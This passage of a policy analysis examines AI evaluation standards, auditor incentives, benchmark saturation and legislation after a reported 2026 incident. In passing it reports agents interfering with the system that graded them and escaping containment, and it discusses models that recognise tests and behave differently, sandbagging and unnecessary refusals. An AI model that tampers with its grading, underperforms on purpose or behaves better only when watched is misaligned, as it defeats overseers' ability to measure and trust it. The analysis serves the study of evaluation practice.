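| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in October | Its policy framework from earlier in 2026 | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Standards body planned by three labs | Hassabis's plan of 14 July | CNN reported it; OpenAI confirmed the talks |
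| Limits on the pace of development | Statement by lab employees in July | Amodei linked to the statement and used its name |
| Embedded evaluators | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Same organisations, narrower task |

The draft bill has the clearest origin, since an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the company's "Advanced AI Framework" from earlier in the year. The terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* are narrower than those in The Decoder's account of the June essay. The government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster from that model, with over 50 deaths or serious injuries or with losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so automated research was no longer a ground for blocking a model.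 A federal judge, not an agency, would order the block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer that would make labs embed outside evaluators. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September.

The standards body also started from an existing plan. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, writes that Hassabis's July article prompted the talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they began before Amodei's essay. It is unclear from either account whether the talks began before 16 July. The idea therefore did not come from the July incidents, though they may have made the companies keener to pursue it.

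The idea of slowing down together is older still. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers stop certain work when a model fails a set of evaluations and resume only once it meets safety thresholds. It described four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. Amodei may not have drawn on the paper, but he did link to *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

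Embedded evaluation has the weakest connection to earlier work. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so the two organisations knew each other, but reviewing a company's reports is a much smaller task than working inside its offices.

This fits Kingdon's account. The proposals came first, and the incidents changed what companies were willing to do about them. In June Amodei wanted the law to require outside testing, and in September he opened his company to evaluators before any law required it.

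But "before" and "after" are hard to compare because the July shock was not the first of the year. Amodei's June proposal cited the effect of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity, and also in June the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Alberto adds that the September essay appeared just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. Any of these events might have prompted the companies to act without the attack on Hugging Face.

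### These were accidents

The July events were mainly failures of containment. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic set out to mislead anyone about a model, which misconduct would require. The agents tried to interfere with the system that graded them, but this was cheating by the models, and the companies disclosed what had happened.

The difference matters for timing because companies react differently to an accident than to misconduct. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the July incident had happened to it, and argued against dismissing the incident as one company's failure. That position is easy to take about a mistake any lab could make. If a lab had faked a safety result, its rivals could gain by presenting the fraud as that lab's problem alone, and the accused lab could gain by denying it. The facts would take longer to establish, and new rules would need penalties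 as well as better procedures.

The 58 days from disclosure to pledge are therefore weak evidence of how fast the field would respond to misconduct. The accidents also do not show how likely misconduct is, so they do not help to estimate p in the cost model for a norm against it.

People wrote about the July attack before they understood it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, for example, called it an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment", although Hugging Face was the victim. People who write rules based on the first public account of a scandal can fix the wrong problem, just as people who write them before a scandal can. A company accused of misconduct would also have more reason to leave that account unclear than a company that had an accident.

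Some of the pledges could also help against misconduct. An evaluator who checks whether a company follows its safety commitments might notice that someone has altered a result. But a team looking for dangerous behaviour might not check whether a launch post compares two scores fairly, and most of the disputes described earlier were about such comparisons.

### Drafting early and adopting later

If proposals usually come before attention, evaluators could write norms now and wait for an event to get them adopted. Clinical trial registration and Europe's road test for car emissions both benefited from earlier preparation.

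The cost model can include this option. If a draft costs 1 to prepare and reduces the cost of writing rules after an episode from 5 to 1, it saves 4 when an episode occurs. With a 0.3 probability of an episode, the expected saving is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the net gain is 0.2.

| | Norm would prevent 40% of the harm | Norm would prevent 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt early | +4.5 | −1.5 |
| Draft early, adopt after an episode | +0.2 | +0.2 |
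| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Drafting a norm is the safer choice for someone who does not know how well the norm would work, but the gain is small because a draft alone does not prevent the first episode. The model leaves out drafting's main advantage, which is a shorter wait for rules that could prevent a second episode.

Draft norms are also untested. Hassabis's plan addresses this by having labs submit models voluntarily at first and making the tests compulsory only after they have proved effective. A voluntary trial can reveal unworkable rules while they are still easy to change, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

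Adoption does not have to depend on a scandal either. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government should specify in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and respond if the technology crosses one. They favour preparations that the government would have little reason to regret if the danger never arrived, and they fear that a public backlash will otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Their subject is the pace of AI research, but evaluators could also set thresholds in advance. For example, a stricter containment rule could take effect when agents first pass an agreed test of hacking ability, even if none has escaped.

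Some norms take so little work that they aren't worth delaying. Disclosing the test harness, naming the funder and stating how many variants a company tested are examples, and these norms are also easy to amend. Suppose such a norm costs 1 to run and has a 50% chance of needing a revision that costs another 1. Its expected cost is then 1.5, and it would need to prevent only 5% of the harm to justify that cost, even if it saved nothing on later rules. Drafting and waiting makes more sense for rules that are hard to undo, such as a legal power to block a release or a requirement to use one particular benchmark.

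Whoever maintains the draft will influence the rules the public eventually gets. If the terms reported in October are accurate, Anthropic's proposal for blocking dangerous models narrowed after the July incidents, when public attention should have made a stronger version easier to pass.

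## How do commercial incentives shape evaluation standards?

The companies that help write evaluation rules also sell the systems those rules cover. A lab can profit from releasing a model before its rivals, publishing scores that make the model look better than theirs, and hiring a lenient auditor. These incentives need different remedies. A penalty for skipping safety tests would not stop a lab from advertising the best of many private leaderboard scores, and an accurate score is not evidence that the auditor was strict.

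The companies kept competing on price as they took up outside evaluation in September 2026. UDN's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型降價搶客* reports that on the day OpenAI announced its plans for outside assessors, it launched two models at half the price of their predecessors. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, at about 40% less than the previous version.

### Two games about testing

Suppose two labs are about to release competing models, and each has to choose between testing fully and cutting corners. The table gives the value of each outcome to one lab, in invented units that combine its sales, reputation and risk of an accident. The two games differ in only one number.

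| The lab | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fully | Tests fully | 3 | 3 |
| Cuts corners | Tests fully | 4 | 2.5 |
| Tests fully | Cuts corners | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts corners | Cuts corners | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests fully, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival cuts corners. Both labs therefore cut corners and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested fully.

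Cutting corners raises a lab's payoff by 1 whether its rival is careful or careless, so a penalty above 1 makes full testing the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a lab that cuts corners gets 2.5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 0.5 instead of 1 against a careless one. But labs will respond to the penalty they expect, which depends on their chance of being caught. If outsiders catch only a quarter of the labs that cut corners, the penalty has to exceed 4.

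In the assurance game, a lab that cuts corners against a careful rival gets only 2.5, perhaps because customers would notice or because its managers fear an accident. Each lab now prefers full testing if the other does it too. Let q be the chance that the rival tests fully. Testing fully is better when:

3q + 1(1 − q) > 2.5q + 2(1 − q)

This simplifies to q > 2/3. A lab that puts q at 50% will cut corners, but if an outside evaluator's report raises its estimate to 80%, it will not, even without a penalty. The same report would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lab gains by cutting corners even when it is certain that its rival will behave well.

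Labs also compete repeatedly. Leading labs release a model about every two months on average (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab could announce that it will test fully only until its rival cuts corners. The rival would gain 1 once by cutting corners and lose 1 in every later round, so it would keep testing if it valued each round at more than half of the one before. This threat works only if labs can see how their rivals test.

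### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

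Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework objected to this clause. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but its minimum would depend on the conduct of a less careful company. If safeguards could be scored out of 10 and a rival released a model with a 3, OpenAI could go down to a 4. The condition about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

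Anthropic's earlier policy set safeguards regardless of what rivals did, though it warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the required safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in a revision of 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this scenario had not yet occurred. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are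 blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

The version in force since July 2026 contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
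| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The promises also don't apply when a close competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the revision. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments, but that this is more honest than silently breaking them later.

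Both companies describe something close to the assurance game, since they present weaker safeguards as a response to careless rivals. Their descriptions are weak evidence that they are in one, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same. Anthropic's promise to delay while its competitors are careful is stronger evidence, since keeping it could cost the company sales. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of those competitors, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack enough information. Outside evaluators could supply some of that information.

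In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and that it has paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so while its competitors were still launching models. The attack on Hugging Face probably reduced what OpenAI could expect to gain from an early release, because a second incident would do it much more damage. If so, the temptation to cut corners may return as people forget the attack.

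The prisoner's dilemma probably describes the reporting of flattering scores better than it describes testing for catastrophic risk. A lab whose model helps someone attack a power grid could face lawsuits and lose customers, whereas a lab that chooses a favourable harness risks little more than criticism. Labs might therefore keep running some safety tests once they can verify that their rivals do the same, but they are more likely to need the threat of a penalty to report scores honestly. A penalty above 1 would work in both games, though someone needs the power to impose it.

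### When a company chooses its own auditor

A company that picks its auditor can get a favourable report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model is borderline and each auditor has an independent 30% chance of judging it safe. If the company can ask three auditors in turn and publish only a favourable verdict, its chance of approval is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Auditors who want repeat business also have a reason to be lenient.

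Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a different conflict of interest. It audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud, according to Koivula and Tlaie. Andersen could have lost both the audit and the consulting work if its audit had been critical. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

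Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The Act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and is funded by compulsory fees. Companies still pay for their own audits, so the reforms reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban on AI evaluators selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Depending on its wording, such a ban might affect Goodfire, which is one of OpenAI's outside assessors but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

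In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) went further by changing who chose and paid the auditor. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have regular environmental audits, and the factories hired and paid the auditors themselves. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly selected some of these factories for a different system. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

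Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. The new system greatly reduced these false readings, and the factories in it then cut their pollution. Because the factories were selected at random, this is much stronger evidence than exists for most auditing reforms. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show whether the random assignment of auditors, the central fund or the repeated measurements mattered most.

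Copying this system for AI would be harder. An inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney again with a second instrument, but someone checking an AI evaluation needs the same model, harness and elicitation to reproduce the result. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories once auditors reported accurately, and more honest evaluations of AI may change little if nobody can act on them.

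### Who pays AI evaluators?

Concern about evaluators' independence predates the 2026 rush to hire them. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, listed six outside organisations that evaluated large-scale risks, and warned of perverse incentives and limited independence.

Much more money is now available for AI evaluation. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round.

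Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. It said it did so because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who criticises a company has to wonder whether it will lose business. An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR did, has less to fear but still needs the developer to grant access.

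| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Available immediately | The evaluator wants repeat work |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and developer agree | No payment from the developer | Unpredictable, and donors influence which risks get attention |
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | No single company controls the payment | Companies can stop paying unless a law compels them |
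| Public budget | A government body | Accountable to the public | Political changes and limits on salaries |

A lottery could choose the evaluator under any of these arrangements, as it did in Gujarat. This would make it harder for companies to seek out lenient evaluators, but it might also assign a cybersecurity specialist to assess a biological risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an expert committee first identify the qualified evaluators, then use rotation or competition if there are several. Companies could object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Because so few organisations can test frontier models, any of these methods would repeatedly select the same ones.

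Koivula and Tlaie suggested a levy of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their 2025 estimate, a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million. Even the higher figure is less than METR raised in six months, so companies could afford the levy, but a fund with only a few contributors could not support many evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and set aside money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever the result. It would not pay more for finding more faults, since that would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

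None of the existing bodies that Kalkar and colleagues offer as models does quite the same job. The accounting board's fees pay for inspecting auditors, not for the audits themselves. Meta put $130 million into a trust to run its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board depends on Meta for further money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can make a firm pay for an independent review, but sometimes lets the firm appoint the reviewer. The Gujarat experiment is a closer match, although the factories' auditors did not have to assess a new product every two months.

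### Can independent verification be captured?

In a proposal published in November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues also warn about independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set criteria. They argue that if lawmakers require such checks before designing the institutions behind them, the companies can capture the process.

Companies influence evaluations through money and by controlling much of what evaluators examine and what the public learns. Evaluators and lab staff also often move in the same professional and social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, so they may overlook the same problems. Kalkar and colleagues argue that concentrating on catastrophic risk lets developers set the agenda and draws attention away from common harms, such as those from systems that screen job applicants.

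Existing laws leave some of these routes open. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verification organisations (IVOs) but does not require any developer to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits by financially independent auditors, but it has not specified who will approve those auditors.

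Developers do not obviously benefit from an evaluation agenda that concentrates on catastrophic risk, because tests for it are among those most likely to delay a release. Shared ideas do not prove capture either. People at METR and at the labs may agree about a danger because they have seen the same evidence, and METR still published what it found about Sol's cheating.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit that introduced the IVO framework in 2025, partly defends the voluntary arrangements. He told CNBC that labs will find it really difficult to work out on their own how to engage with evaluators, but that "it's a muscle worth developing in the interim" while the government's role is unclear. But he also said that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large labs for revenue could start rubber-stamping the labs' work.

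The solution Kalkar and colleagues propose could itself be captured. It needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, certifiers and an arbitration authority, most of which do not exist yet. Companies could lobby all of them, and influence over the fund would affect every evaluation it paid for. The proposal's supporters also have interests. All four of its writers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would gain from laws that require more evaluations. Fathom helped draft language for the federal FRONTIER Act. Any board running such a fund should therefore exclude both evaluators and AI companies, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

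### Commercial reasons to want standards

Some commercial pressure favours standards. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system cannot check it thoroughly, because the developer holds the training data and test records. A recognised evaluation would let buyers compare suppliers, and let a careful supplier charge more. These incentives are strongest for faults that harm the buyer. A bank cares whether a model invents figures in a report, but it may not pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon.

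Insurers could reward testing with lower premiums, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for well-run plants. Koivula and Tlaie point out that this is harder for general-purpose AI because its risks are systemic and global. Insurers usually rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, whereas one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers before someone gets hurt. Koivula and Tlaie consider strong liability laws necessary for insurance discounts to work. But some legal incentives could also increase demand for lenient evaluators. Under Connecticut's HB 5222, a company that passes verification can get supporting evidence for civil cases. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Together, such rules would give companies legal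 protection for passing an easy test and leave careless evaluators with little legal risk.

Investors who plan to hold their shares for years lose money if an accident forces a company to withdraw its main product, but those who plan to sell after the next launch can gain from a high evaluation score even if it is misleading. Both groups would find it easier to compare labs if outsiders checked the scores, as auditors check company accounts.

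Common tests would also save money. If five labs each have 20 large customers, and every customer insists on its own test, the labs have to run 100 tests for each round of releases. With one test that every customer accepts, they run five. Likewise, five labs and six evaluators need 30 agreements if every pair negotiates its own terms, but only 11 if each signs one with a central body. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed their consortium partly to simplify this kind of coordination.

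### Smaller rivals and competition law

The same required evaluation can burden a small company much more than a large one. Suppose it costs $5 million. A lab with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the evaluation, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. A large lab might support the requirement because it improves safety, because it holds back competitors, or for both reasons.

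Rule-makers can limit the burden on small developers by scaling fees to company size or by exempting them. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller companies unnecessary compliance work, and the FRONTIER Act would apply only to very large ones. But size is a poor guide to danger, since a small company can remove the safeguards from a capable open-weight model. A rule based on capability would cover that company, though the company would first have to pay for a test to find out whether the rule applied. Using cheap screening tests and requiring full evaluations only for models near a danger threshold would keep that cost down.

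Courts applying the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, are usually harshest on agreements about prices or output, and more willing to weigh the benefits of a technical standard. Labs that agree on how to count cheating in a test therefore run less legal risk than labs that agree to delay their releases, because an agreed delay resembles a limit on output.

Citing safety does not automatically protect an industry's rules from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction. Ten years later, the court ruled in *Allied Tube* that a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring was not immune from antitrust liability. The company and its allies had packed a private association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of the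 association's electrical code.

An AI standards body could reduce its legal risk by admitting smaller labs, publishing technical reasons for its requirements and letting each company choose its own release dates. Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent nonprofit to run their assessment fund partly because of antitrust concerns. These precautions help labs use common measurements and share information, which may be enough in the assurance game. The prisoner's dilemma requires a penalty, and a court may well object if competitors agree to punish a lab for releasing a model too soon. A legislature could impose the same penalty without an agreement between the labs.

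## How can standards keep up with rapidly changing systems?

A law punishing labs for skipping a required evaluation would achieve little once the evaluation had stopped measuring anything useful. Leading tests of frontier AI systems now become outdated within a year or two, while a formal international standard usually takes about three years to write.

### How tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

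The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were so faulty that no model could get credit for them, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 9% (5/0.58) on the sound problems. The higher score, 97.6%, leaves room for the next model to gain only about one problem, however much better it is.

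SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful for other reasons. It consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves one when its fix passes automatic checks. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and dropped it in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of those (59.4%) had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in frontier models' training data.

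These faults distort scores in opposite directions. If the 82 faulty checks rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer could score no more than 83.6%, while a model that had memorised the accepted repairs could score 100%. A very high score might therefore indicate contamination. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked where faulty checks were most likely.

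OpenAI then favoured a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew its support for it in July. OpenAI conducted both audits itself. A developer that audits benchmarks could retire one on which a rival leads, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and in September Epoch also rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed. A norm could still leave such decisions to someone who does not sell a model.

METR has struggled to keep its task suite hard enough. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) wrote in its progress report for February that even the larger suite was nearly saturated. When a suite is nearly saturated, results depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. For example, according to METR, the regularization fix of March 2026 lowered 50% horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones.

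The November update added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A test suite can therefore be too easy for one kind of work even when no model can yet do another kind.

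Harder tasks help only temporarily. If the longest horizon that METR could measure reliably rose tenfold, from 16 hours to 160, the increase would cover about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling. Each attempt at a 160-hour task would also take one of METR's paid professionals four working weeks.

Saturation also removes a common argument for releasing a model. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained in January 2025 that labs had implicitly relied on low scores, assuming that a model that could not pass a biology quiz could hardly help build a biological weapon. But models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release. On Lab-Bench, a biology test released in July 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting laboratory instructions by September, against about 79% for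 human experts. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but its developer needs another reason to call it safe, such as evidence that its safeguards work.

### How long formal standards take

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Committees need that time to draft the text, collect comments from national bodies and vote. ISO then reviews each standard at least every five years.

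The European Union's AI Act shows how such a timetable can slip. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that companies could follow to comply with the Act.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 |
| Original deadline for the standards | April 2025 |
| CEN and CENELEC's later target for the main standards | Last quarter of 2026 |
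| Original start of most duties for high-risk systems | August 2026 |
| New start dates for high-risk duties | December 2027 and August 2028 |

In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to drop the separate final vote on a standard if the draft had passed its public enquiry. The EU also postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late. Most of these standards concern high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until standards exist. Independent experts finished that code in about ten months.

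Standards are also harder to write for general-purpose AI. In a comment to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) compared it with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. That software has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, so a committee can specify what to test. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do.

If a quantity doubles every d months, its growth over m months is:

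growth = 2^(m/d)

| Doubling time | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 35-fold |
| 4 months | 512-fold |
| 3.6 months | 1,024-fold |

METR estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and several later estimates put the doubling time close to four months. Over three years, a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 4 would double the final task length. At a four-month doubling time, task length would grow 16-fold during the EU's 16-month postponement.

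Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, and its pace may change. METR studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

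### Why longer tasks do not mean proportionally more risk

A 512-fold increase in task length would not make a model 512 times as dangerous. METR's curve shows one reason. Setting its steepness, β, to 1 and using natural logarithms simplifies the chance that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t to:

p = h / (h + t)

Consider a cyberattack that would take a human expert 40 hours.

| Model's 50% horizon | Chance of completing the attack in one attempt |
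|---|---|
| 5 hours | 11% |
| 20 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 320 hours | 89% |
| 2,560 hours | 98% |

The last horizon is 512 times as long as the first, but the chance of success is only about nine times as high. Most of the increase comes early, so a standard that applied only at very long horizons would take effect too late to catch it. An attacker who can easily retry may not need to wait for a longer horizon. If each attempt independently has an 11% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 90%.

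Completing a task is also only part of causing harm. Someone has to want the result, get past the safeguards and, for a biological weapon, obtain and handle the materials. A longer task horizon might make no difference if one of these steps stops the attack, or a large difference if the missing step was planning. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks make a similar mistake by reducing safety to a pass rate and ignoring severity. It points out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

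Benchmarks are also biased towards clear-cut work, Naam argues, because evaluators need tasks that a machine can mark. He adds that the gap between extrapolated horizons and real work at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. His figures are a reason not to set a danger threshold in hours of task length alone.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If the model then behaves differently, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, as it was for Volkswagen's cars. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, v its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises the test, and u its rate when it does not. An evaluator will measure:

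measured rate = a·v + (1 − a)·u

Take two models that behave identically except that the newer one is better at spotting tests.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognised | 80% | 95% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises the test | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehaviour when it does not | 5% | 5% |
| Measured misbehaviour | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The older model would fail a standard with a 1.5% limit and the newer one would pass, although both would misbehave 5% of the time in real use.

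Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will judge them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. If that finding holds more widely, a test could remain useful for ranking models after it had stopped reliably measuring how often they misbehave, so a rule that compares a model with its predecessor might last longer than one with a fixed limit. However, the evidence is OpenAI's own and concerns only one kind of behaviour.

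METR (2026), an outside reviewer, raised the same concern about Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment, and noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic later wrote that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic was also concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

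Measurements of test awareness are uncertain. Researchers often look for suspicion in a model's output, which misses any model that notices the test without mentioning it. The measured rate also depends on how researchers count. Some testing software returns to an earlier point in the conversation when a model expresses suspicion, then continues differently. If the model expresses suspicion in one of three versions, researchers might record a rate of 100%, 33% or zero, depending on whether they count suspicion in any version, average across all three or count only the last.

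More realistic tests help for a time. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, while another model imitates the tools. But the imitated tools can be inconsistent, and OpenAI warns that a new generation of models may recognize a setting as artificial even if the previous one did not.

### Long conversations and agents

Many safety tests were designed for chatbots and judge a single answer to a single prompt. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends testing whole conversations as well. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, but together they amount to a plan for a romance scam.

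Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation. Suppose each answer has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate. Over 20 answers, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

The same model would therefore pass 98% of single-question tests and 67% of conversations. A standard has to specify conversation length, or the two rates will seem to conflict.

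The paper also criticises tests that only count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score while failing to direct anyone to human help. Anthropic wants evaluators to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

To make conversations realistic, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and react to what the tested model writes. This can reveal gradual changes in behaviour that a fixed script would miss, but each conversation is different, so two evaluators cannot run exactly the same test. They can compare only average results over many conversations, which also depend on which model plays the user.

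Agents have tools and permissions as well as conversing with users, and a user can split a harmful project into many requests that each involve a small action. Tests often cover either tool use in a single request or long conversations without tools. The government and Delphi guidance discussed earlier left out most of the problems specific to agents.

Agent tests can also cause harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access, and added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed access. An isolated network is safer, but it gives the model another sign that the situation is artificial.

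### Rules about process

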